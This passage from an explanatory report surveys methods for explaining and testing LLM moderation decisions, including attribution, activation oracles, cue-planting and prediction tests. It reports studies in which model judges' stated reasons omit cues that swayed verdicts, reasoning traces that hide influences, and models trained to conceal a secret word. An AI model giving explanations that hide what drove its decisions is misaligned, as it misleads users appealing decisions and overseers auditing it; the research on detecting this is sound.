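Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When simply asked for a minimal edit that would change its own label, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of the film reviews, the largest Llama model on 82%, and the largest Qwen model on 94%. Across all the tests, each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the label.

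Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. This is compatible with the later study's result, because their smallest model had 27 billion parameters and the models that did worst in the later study were much smaller. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text survived, but couldn't measure whether a smaller edit would have been enough to change the label. One of their sample prompts changes a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" and unengaging into one that calls it "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit is short and flips the label, but it doesn't show whether "dull" alone would have made the review negative.

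A more elaborate prompt can make the edits look better without making them more faithful. In one version of the experiment, the model had to list the words behind its label before it edited them. In 15 of 20 settings, this version gave the closest match to the words human annotators had marked. But compared with the plain request, the share of flipped labels rose in 11 settings and fell in 9, including every setting with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters or more. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the listed words may reflect the prompt's structure more than the model's decision process.

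A platform can ask a model for twenty edits instead of accepting the first, test each in a new conversation, and keep the smallest one that flips the label. Testing ensures that the explanation is valid, apart from random variation between runs, but a smaller edit that flips the label may exist. The extra calls cost money, but only appealed comments need them.

### Measuring how much each part contributed

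An attribution gives each part of the comment a number for its contribution to the output. The most direct method is to delete parts and see how the score changes. Suppose the platform deletes two phrases from the comment, "are a plague on this town" and "Clear them out", and model A returns these invented scores for "remove".

| Phrases left in the comment | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| "are a plague on this town" | 0.5 |
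| "Clear them out" | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The two phrases together raise the score by 0.8, which we want to divide between them. Removing "plague" from the full comment lowers the score by 0.7, and removing "Clear them out" lowers it by 0.4. These drops add up to 1.1 rather than 0.8 because the phrases reinforce each other, so this method counts part of their effect twice.

The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by adding the phrases one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the result.

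- If "plague" comes first, it adds 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and "Clear them out" then adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
- If "Clear them out" comes first, it adds 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and "plague" then adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The Shapley value of "plague" is therefore (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55, and that of "Clear them out" is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25. They add up to exactly 0.8. For n parts, where N is the set of all parts and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S remain, the general formula is:

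φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

These two numbers don't show how the phrases work together. On its own, "plague" adds 0.4 and "Clear them out" adds 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. With a cut-off of 0.6, removing either phrase would be enough to keep the comment up, but this can't be worked out from 0.55 and 0.25 alone. When there are only a few phrases, it's better to show the whole table of scores.

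The number of versions doubles with each added part, so 10 parts need 1,024 versions and 20 need over a million. Two common methods therefore score only a sample of the versions. KernelSHAP uses the sample to estimate Shapley values. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's scores on altered copies of the text and reports the formula's coefficients.

All of this requires a score. If a closed model returns only labels, the platform can run each version repeatedly and use the share of "remove" labels as the score. With 25 runs per version, the standard error of that share can be as high as 0.1, so the two-phrase example would take 100 calls and still give a fairly rough answer. If the model writes reasoning before its label, the platform also has to average its scores over several runs, as Liu and colleagues did.

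Results also depend on what replaces the removed text. The platform could delete "are a plague on this town", which leaves a broken sentence, or replace it with "are a nuisance in this town", which leaves an ordinary complaint. The model may score the two versions differently, which would change the contribution attributed to "plague". Researchers call the replacement the baseline, and an attribution is hard to interpret unless the platform states which baseline it used.

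Gradient methods avoid rerunning the model on many versions of the input, but they need the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. The simplest gradient methods need only one pass backwards through the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, dividing the score for the chosen label among the parts of each layer in turn until every input token has a share.

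Relevance can be assigned to text the commenter didn't write. Brandl and Eberle found that the most relevant tokens were typically in the instructions, such as the definition of the class or the question itself. In a moderation prompt, the policy might get most of the relevance. That explanation could be faithful, since the label does depend on the policy, but the commenter wouldn't learn from it which of their words mattered.

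Attribution methods often disagree about the same output of the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods to several classifiers, including a small neural network that sorted news texts by topic. For that network, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important. Most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time.

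Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements in their work. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. The researchers also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

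Some of this disagreement is easy to explain, because the methods calculate different things. Take an invented model with the formula:

score = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10

The gradient is 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ looks more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 and 5, so x₂ looks more important. Both answers are right, because a small change in x₁ would move the score more than the same change in x₂, but x₂ accounts for more of the current score.

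The same division appeared when Krishna and colleagues tested classifiers on data about criminal defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along the path from a baseline to the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In the invented formula, SmoothGrad would give the same result as plain gradients, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the same result as gradient times input.

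*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training a model so that explanation methods agree more about it. That doesn't help a platform whose model is already trained, and two methods can agree while both are unfaithful. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found the same disagreement on the data about defendants and examined how the choice of baseline leads to misinterpretation. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compared the patterns of scores that different methods give to the words of a sentence.

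*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between methods is informative about the methods only if they measure the same thing. Its protocol first checks that both methods explain the same score and divide the input into the same parts, then compares how each method treats missing parts. A method that gives a different ranking each time it runs with identical settings is unstable, but a plain gradient and KernelSHAP should be expected to disagree because they measure different things. Before choosing a method, the platform should therefore decide whether it wants to know how sensitive the score is to a phrase or how much of the score the phrase accounts for.

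### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes between receiving its input and producing its output. A researcher with access to them can look for information that isn't in the model's answer. Researchers can apply three recent methods to a single output, but the methods reveal different things about it.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led to one output token. Researchers first train a separate tool to break the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as mentions of disease. The graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others and the output. For the invented comment, a graph might show "plague" activating a disease feature that raises the probability of "remove". A researcher could then suppress that feature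 and see whether the label changes. Of the three methods, only this one proposes a mechanism and lets researchers test it. However, building and interpreting a graph takes specialist work. Each graph also covers only one token, so if the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning before the label, a graph of the label may lead mostly back to the end of that paragraph.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to study. To question model A about the invented comment, the platform would run model A on the comment and save its activations from a middle layer. It would then add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, and ask an ordinary question such as "Does this text attack a religious group?"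 The researchers scale each saved activation v to match the size of the oracle's activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the saved activation contributes its direction but not its original size.

Training an oracle took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer one for a model with 70 billion. After training, answering a question takes about as much computation as any other prompt. The researchers tested the oracles on models trained to hide something. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals.

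Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, because they aren't trained to express uncertainty. An oracle also can't show how the model reached its output. Even if it correctly reports that model A's activations contain information about religion, model A may not have used that information to choose its label.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out a further problem, that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer about the Mill Road comment, which anyone can already read, would then be one more model's opinion of the comment, with no special connection to model A's judgement. The paper also lists vague and invented answers as current problems, and proposes better training data and activations from several layers as partial remedies. *When Activation Oracles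 Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts.

The newest of these methods, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each output responds to each input. Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) that the lens measures the average effect of an activation on the model's later output across many contexts. Researchers can use it to list the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, even if it never does. If "disease" appeared on that list before model A wrote its label, this would be some evidence that the comparison with a disease influenced the label.

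It would still be weak evidence about a single label. The lens uses an average over many contexts, so the effect in this comment could be different. Anthropic also reports that the concepts the lens finds affect the model's performance on some tasks, but that most of what the model does, including fluent speech and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve them. A quick classification might not involve them much either, so a concept missing from the list could still have affected the label.

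A customer of a closed model can't use any of these methods, because the provider returns text and perhaps some probabilities, but no activations or weights. Running one of them on an open model instead, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does in a small example with the Jacobian lens, would explain the open model's output, not the closed model's. The provider could run them itself. Karvonen and colleagues included Claude Haiku 3.5 in their experiments, and the team members who ran that part work at Anthropic. For now, a customer who wants such an explanation has to ask the provider and can do little to check the answer.

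### Choosing a method

The first four rows of this table are open to customers of a closed model. The others require the model's weights or activations.

| Question | Method | Access | Cost for one case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reasons does the model give? | Free-text self-explanation | Prompt | A few extra sentences | The reasons are convincing but did not produce the label, or asking for them changes it |
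| Which words does the model point to? | Quoted words, with a limit on their number | Prompt | A few extra words | The model quotes too much, or only what a person would quote |
| What change would have kept the comment up? | Counterfactual explanation, tested in a new conversation | Prompt | At least three calls, and more to find a small change | The change is far too large or does not flip the label |
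| How much did each phrase contribute? | Removing phrases, with Shapley values | Scores, or labels from repeated runs | Up to 2ⁿ versions for n phrases | The result depends on what replaces the missing text |
| How much did each word contribute in a long text? | Gradients or relevance propagation | Weights | One or more backward passes | Methods disagree because they measure different things |
| What information did the model have available? | Activation oracle or Jacobian lens | Activations, and weights for the lens | Low once the tool exists | The reading is wrong, or the information did not affect the label |
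| Through which steps did the model reach the label? | Attribution graph | Weights and activations | Specialist work | The graph covers only one token and may lead back to the written reasoning |

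## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Model A's rationale for removing the invented Mill Road comment is that the comment targets people for their religion and likens them to a disease. The platform would like to compare this rationale with a record of how model A decided, to find out whether those reasons produced the label. The only complete record is the computation itself, and as Zhao and Daumé (2025) remark in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, a person could not understand it.

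The words that people marked in the comment can't be treated as the correct explanation either, because they show which reasons convince people. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) faced this problem in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, where they wanted to train models on faithful explanations. Researchers can judge faithfulness only from how a model behaves, so they had no correct explanations to train on and had to build substitutes.

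Practical tests are therefore indirect. The tester assumes that the explanation is true, predicts what the model should do with a different input, and runs the model on that input. A wrong prediction is evidence against the explanation, but a correct one does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

Even a failed check can mislead, because the tests lean on assumptions that language models often break. Herrewijnen and colleagues take up three that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified, and argue that none of them holds for language models:

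- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. (In the invented case, models B and C both returned "keep" for incompatible reasons.)
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. (Removing one comma can change a language model's output.)
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. (In the invented scores for model A, "plague" and "Clear them out" together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.)

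### Deleting the cited words

If a model's label really depended on the words it cites, removing those words should change the label. Doi and colleagues run the test like this:

1. The model labels a text and lists the words that mattered most.
2. A program replaces those words with "[REDACTED]", which keeps the sentence roughly grammatical.
3. The model labels the edited text in a new conversation.
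4. If the label changes, the explanation passes.

The test used two sizes of Tulu 2, an older open model, and limited each explanation to one word. Across three classification tasks, removing that word changed the label in only 12% to 25% of cases.

Much of this poor result comes from the one-word limit. The researchers also tried removing each word in turn to find the one that lowered the probability of the label most. On a sample of short messages that the models had sorted by sentiment, removing that word changed the label only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Removing the word each model chose itself changed the label 12% and 13% of the time. Often no single word decides the label, so the fair comparison is with about a third, and the models still did much worse than that.

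Allowing more words makes the test easier to pass. Without a word limit, the smaller model's score on sentiment rose from 12% to 22%. A model that listed every word in the text would probably pass most of the time, since nothing would be left to classify. Doi and colleagues therefore compare explanations of equal length in most of their experiments. A platform should do the same, because Brandl and Eberle's models quoted so much when they had no limit.

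If the model returns scores, the tester can measure how much the output changes as well as whether the label changes. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version of the test in which removing a part of the input should change the output in proportion to the importance the explanation gives that part.

In the invented case, the rationale fails this second requirement. Deleting either "are a plague on this town" or "Clear them out" was enough to change model A's label. The rationale cites the comparison with a disease, which did influence the label, but never mentions "Clear them out". A tester who deleted only the cited words would have missed this omission.

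Deletion is also a poor test of some rationales for "keep". Model B's rationale for keeping the comment was that "plague" is an ordinary insult. Deleting "plague" makes the comment milder, so model B would presumably still keep it, and the unchanged label would be no evidence against the rationale.

The bigger problem is that the edited text is unnatural. "That lot from the temple on Mill Road [REDACTED]. Clear them out." looks like a comment with a slur already censored, and a model might remove it for that reason. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) explain in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that text with gaps is unlike the text the model learned from, so the model's output partly reflects accidents such as the random initial values of its weights. They propose changing the training process, which doesn't help a platform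 using a model that somebody else has already trained.

Prompted language models create additional problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may refuse to answer when the text looks strange, or may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed. The unchanged label is then hard to interpret. The model may not have needed those words, which would make the explanation unfaithful, or it may have relied on them in the original text and guessed when they were missing.

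The tester can partly control for unnatural text and the model's ordinary variation between runs by deleting the cited words from one copy of each comment and the same number of uncited words from another, then running both copies several times. Suppose deleting the cited words changes 60 labels out of 100 and deleting the uncited words changes 25. The difference of 35 is better evidence of the cited words' effect than the 60, because unnatural text and variation between runs affect both results. The tester can also replace the cited words with a milder phrase, which keeps the text more natural.

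### Planting a cue

Deletion starts from the words in the explanation, so it is poorly suited to finding influences that the explanation omits. To look for these, a tester can add a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict, vary it, and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) did this with six older models acting as judges. Each judge read two answers to a question, chose the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers used 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of answers to factual questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After the two answers, they added a made-up label for each, for example saying that one was written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Then they swapped the labels and ran the judge again. They set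 the temperature to zero to keep random variation out of the comparison.

They report two figures. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label. The verdict shift rate is, by their definition, the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables actually report something slightly different:

shift = (share of pairs where the judge picks the first answer when it is labelled "new") − (the same share when it is labelled "old")

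If a fraction f of the verdicts follow the "new" label and a fraction g follow the "old" one, this shift is f − g, while the share of verdicts that changed is f + g. A shift of 30 points therefore means that at least 30 verdicts in 100 changed. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a precursor with two judges, reported that GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled new and 42% when it was labelled old, and that no rationale from either judge mentioned a label.

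These are the 2026 results for the date labels, for five of the judges:

| Judge | Shift on factual answers (points) | Rationales mentioning the date | Shift on stories (points) | Rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

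The remaining judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the date. An auditor reading these judges' reasons would have missed almost all of the date's influence, except with Gemma and Qwen on factual answers.

The date may be relevant to factual answers, since a scientific answer from 1950 may well be outdated. That would justify the shift in judgment on those answers, but not the omission of the date from the explanation, which could have cited it as a reason for preferring the newer answer.

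Qwen's 57% is the share of all rationales that mention the date, including those for pairs where the label made no difference, so even a perfectly faithful judge wouldn't reach 100%. Qwen mentioned the date at least as often as its verdicts changed, but the published figures don't show whether those mentions appeared in the rationales for the changed verdicts. Mentioning the date also didn't stop it from influencing the verdict.

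The ethnicity labels show the opposite mismatch. On factual answers, Qwen mentioned the supposed author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales and Gemma in 25%, although the net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. A rationale can therefore mention something that had little or no influence, or at least none in a consistent direction. A small net shift can hide verdicts that moved in opposite directions and cancelled out, and with 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could also be chance. For the same reasons, the small shifts for gender (between −6 and +4 points) don't rule out that it affected some verdicts.

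Qwen's choices shifted 74 points towards stories labelled as the work of "educated" authors, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers (about 23 points against 18), but the rationales for stories mentioned the labels less often (2% against 10%). Perhaps a vague standard such as literary quality makes it easier to give another reason for the choice. If so, the vaguer parts of a moderation policy should get the most testing.

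A platform could adapt the method without inventing authors. Meta's sample prompt, for example, already includes the account's stated country, so the platform could submit the Mill Road comment several times with each of two countries. If the label changed with the country and no rationale mentioned it, the platform would have found an influence that an appeal based on the rationale could not address.

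### Predicting the model's answer to a similar case

A faithful explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Model A's rationale is that the comment attacks people for their religion. Suppose a similar comment reads, "That lot from the chess club on Mill Road are a plague on this town. Clear them out." A reader who believed the rationale would expect model A to keep this comment, since chess players aren't a protected group. If model A removes it, the rationale has misled the reader.

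*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar question from the same real dataset, differing in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A second model, the predictor, gets the original question and answer and guesses how the first model will answer the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the similar question, and the researchers count how many guesses were right.

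The result is the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 33%. A gain of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0% means they didn't help, and a negative gain means the predictor did worse with them.

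The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as predictors. All 18 models showed gains, from 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is a gain of 35% because their error rate fell by that proportion, from 27.5% to 17.9%. The smallest models had the lowest gains, but among the proprietary models size and gain had no clear link.

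Even a perfect explanation wouldn't reach 100% on this test, because a model that varies from run to run is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated the highest achievable score for two open models by running them many times. It was 78% for Qwen3 32B, which scored 36%, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for only part of the gap between these models' scores and 100%.

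The gain also depends on the predictor model. Calculated from the published accuracies, it is about 34% with Qwen3 32B and about 24% with the stronger GPT-5 mini, which was already more accurate without explanations. Without explanations, all the predictors predicted too many changes. With explanations, they were less likely to predict a change where there was none. Part of the gain may therefore come from a general correction that has little to do with the details of any explanation.

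The researchers tested whether a model has any special insight into itself by replacing each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
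| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations did better than explanations from other models in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The advantage seems real, since it also appears for the Gemma models, which produce no separate reasoning that the explanation could draw on. But it is small, because explanations from another model that had seen only the question and the answer provided around nine-tenths of the gain. Self-explanations are apparently useful mostly because they give a sensible account of why some model might give that answer.

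The average also combines very different results. The gain was 43% on questions about diabetes and 6% on moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning its explanations made predictions worse. Moderation probably lies somewhere between a table of medical measurements and a moral dilemma, but neither figure is enough to estimate its gain.

Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose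 to swerve.

### Why the two kinds of test seem to disagree

Rationales look nearly worthless as evidence in the cue study but fairly useful in the prediction study. These findings are compatible because the tests vary different things. In the prediction test, the similar cases differ in features such as education or blood pressure, which are central to the question and which the model would be expected to discuss. An explanation that described the effects of those features quite accurately but didn't mention a date printed at the bottom of the page would still score well, because no date changes between the cases.

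*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects to cue tests on different grounds, because they work only on models the cue influences. If a stronger model ignores the date, its verdict doesn't change, and there is no influence for the rationale to mention. The test then shows that the date didn't affect the verdict, but not whether the model's explanations are faithful. The paper calls this a vanishing signal and argues that it makes such tests unsuitable for the strongest models.

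Stronger models may still have concealed influences, although the objection is fair for crude artificial labels and the judges in the cue study were older models. The driving example is in effect an unplanned cue test. The victims' gender was part of the dilemma and the choice depended on it, but the stated principle didn't mention it. A platform can test for such influences by varying details that its own prompts contain, such as the account's country or the name of the group.

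The paper acknowledges that the gain is an average, and may not give enough assurance where safety requires guarantees about the worst case. Someone who appeals a removal has only one explanation to go on. If GPT-5.2's rate carried over to moderation, about 77 explanations in every 1,000 would be highly misleading for some similar comment, and nothing in the text would identify them. An operator can use the prediction test to find out whether a model's explanations are worth having at all. To challenge a particular explanation, the tester has to delete phrases from that comment, change its details and try close variants like the one about the chess club.

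### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. The trace may not show how the model actually decided, even though it reads like a record of the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces are faithful by planting hints in the prompt. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report in *Faithful or Fabricated* that the traces of then state-of-the-art reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer. The results for those particular models are now dated, but they showed that a trace, like a short rationale, can omit something that influenced the answer.

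Developers have also been cautious about traces. In its October 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Anthropic said it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". OpenAI likewise warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented content. Traces can still be useful, but a customer shouldn't present one as proof of how the model decided when the developer doesn't claim that much for it.

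The prediction test compares traces and explanations more directly. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full traces are available, the researchers gave the predictors either the trace or the short explanation meant for the user. The short explanations consistently helped more. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part of the trace. Raising the reasoning effort improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's.

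A platform should still keep the traces it can get. If a trace shows model A weighing the account's country, the platform has reason to run the label again with another country. A trace that leaves out the country is much weaker evidence that the country didn't affect the label.

All these results come from models with no obvious incentive to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* leaves open how well the results apply to a model that tries to hide its reasoning.

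### Making explanations more faithful

One remedy is to lock in the evidence before the model states a preference. Tapwal and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that compared summaries of the same document. The model first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supports each note with a quotation, and can't change the notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict.

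In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so they differed little in quality. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program. In one experiment, they asked the judge for a verdict with the labels swapped, then revealed the correct labels.

| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
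|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief reason | 76% to 85% |
| Verdict after considering the four criteria | 76% to 82% |
| Notes locked before scoring | 5% to 22% |

The ranges cover the five judges. When they saw no labels, the judges also declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs with locked notes, against almost none with the simplest procedure, and a judge that declares a tie has less reason to change its verdict. Ties probably don't explain the whole effect, since judges that only considered the criteria declared ties on 71% to 84% of pairs and still changed most of their verdicts after the correction.

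In another experiment, telling a judge to consider criteria backfired. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With the simplest procedure, 30% to 55% of the rationales echoed the padding, for instance by praising detail. This rose to between 48% and 70% with the criteria and fell to between 15% and 26% with locked notes. A checklist on its own apparently gives the model more headings for justifying a preference it already has.

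The size of the effect is encouraging, but the study covers only summaries and small models and reports no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues also say that resistance to cues is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons unrelated to its verdict.

For the Mill Road comment, a platform could have model A write notes on each of the rule's two conditions, with quotations, and then make a second call that chooses the label from the notes and the rule, without seeing the comment. If the notes left out "Clear them out", the phrase could affect the label only through its influence on the notes. The platform would pay for an extra call and lose any nuance missing from the notes.

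The other remedy is training. Zhao and Daumé start from the observation that a faithful explanation shouldn't support a label and its opposite equally well. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gives a hotel review's positive language as a reason for believing that it is genuine, and also as a reason for believing that it is fake. They measure consistency by checking whether an explanation e makes the model's own label a more or less likely, given the question q:

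consistency = log [ P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e) ] − log [ P(a | q) / P(not a | q) ]

Suppose model A gives "remove" a probability of 0.8 based on the comment alone, and 0.6 based on the comment and its own explanation. With natural logarithms, the consistency is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. The value is negative because the explanation lowers the probability of the label it was supposed to justify.

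For three older models that sorted reviews into genuine and fake, between 62% and 86% of the explanations had a negative consistency score. Zhao and Daumé then had each model write 80 explanations for every review in its training set, ranked them by consistency, and trained the model to prefer those near the top to those near the bottom. Average consistency rose for all three models on both sets of reviews, but stayed below zero in three of the six combinations of model and review set.

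More consistent explanations could still be unfaithful, so the researchers tested faithfulness separately. They trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 examples of another model's labels and explanations, then tested how well it predicted that model's labels on new reviews. The student's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher when it learned from the consistent explanations than from the original ones. The largest increase was from 75.5 to 85.2.

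Doi and colleagues trained their models on the substitute explanations they had built, which were based on the single word whose removal most lowered the probability of the label. The share of explanations that passed their test rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. When the smaller model named the most important word on the sentiment task, the share rose from 12% to 30%. The improvement is partly due to overlap between training and testing, since deleting words produced the training examples and was also much of the test. But training on one type of explanation also improved others. A model trained to name the most important word got better at rewriting the text to change the label, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pick out that word.

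A platform that rents a closed model usually can't use Doi and colleagues' training method or Zhao and Daumé's, because both require changing the model's weights, and Zhao and Daumé's also requires its output probabilities. The platform can still lock the evidence, which takes only a different prompt and one or two extra calls.

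## Finding out why two models gave different labels

In the invented case, models A and B differ only on condition 2, whether the Mill Road comment denies the group's humanity or calls for harm. Model A's output cited the comparison with a disease, while model B's described the comment as an ordinary insult and a request for an empty building.

Comparing the two rationales shows what the models disagree about, but not why. Each rationale gives reasons for its own label, but neither mentions anything that would have changed it. Model B might define denying humanity more narrowly than model A, or it might use the same definition but interpret the comment as milder. Its label might also change from one run to the next. Or it might have reacted to a word that neither rationale mentions, then produced a reason that fit the label.

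A model can also easily give reasons for either label, as with the hotel review that GPT-4 could argue was genuine or fake. A model's own explanation predicts its answers only slightly better than another model's explanation does, so B's rationale may contain little that is specific to B. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time and checking whether the two models' answers converge.

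### What to test, and in what order

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Nothing: run the same prompt about 20 times on each model | Both models return both answers, at similar rates |
| Different cut-offs | Adjust one model's cut-off over a batch of comments | Most disagreements disappear, because both models rank the comments in nearly the same order |
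| Different readings of the rule | Give both models the same written definition of the disputed term | The models agree under that definition, and both change their answer under a different one |
| Different readings of the facts | State the disputed fact in the prompt | The models agree once the prompt states the fact, and both change their answer if it states the opposite |
| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | Change a detail that shouldn't matter under the rule | One model's answer changes, the other's doesn't, and the disagreement disappears |

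Chance comes first because every other test compares answers before and after a change, and nobody can interpret that comparison without knowing how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Cut-offs are easy to check if the platform already stores scores. The rule comes before the facts because the definition of a term determines which facts matter. Irrelevant cues come last because the list of possible cues is endless, and the platform can test only those someone has thought of.

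A disagreement can have several causes. If a test removes only part of the disagreement, the platform should continue down the list.

### Chance and cut-offs

The invented platform runs condition 2 through each model another 20 times, with the same prompt and settings. Model A answers yes 20 times and model B answers no 19 times. If both models had the same chance of answering yes, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion tries. At these rates, a run of A and a run of B would differ 95% of the time, while two runs of B would differ only about 10% of the time, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the different labels.

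Such consistency is common, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found it in their judges, but it isn't safe to assume. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, found that agreement between two identical passes by the same judge ranged from 0.643 to 0.977. If a judge is near the bottom of that range, its apparent disagreement with another model could easily be noise.

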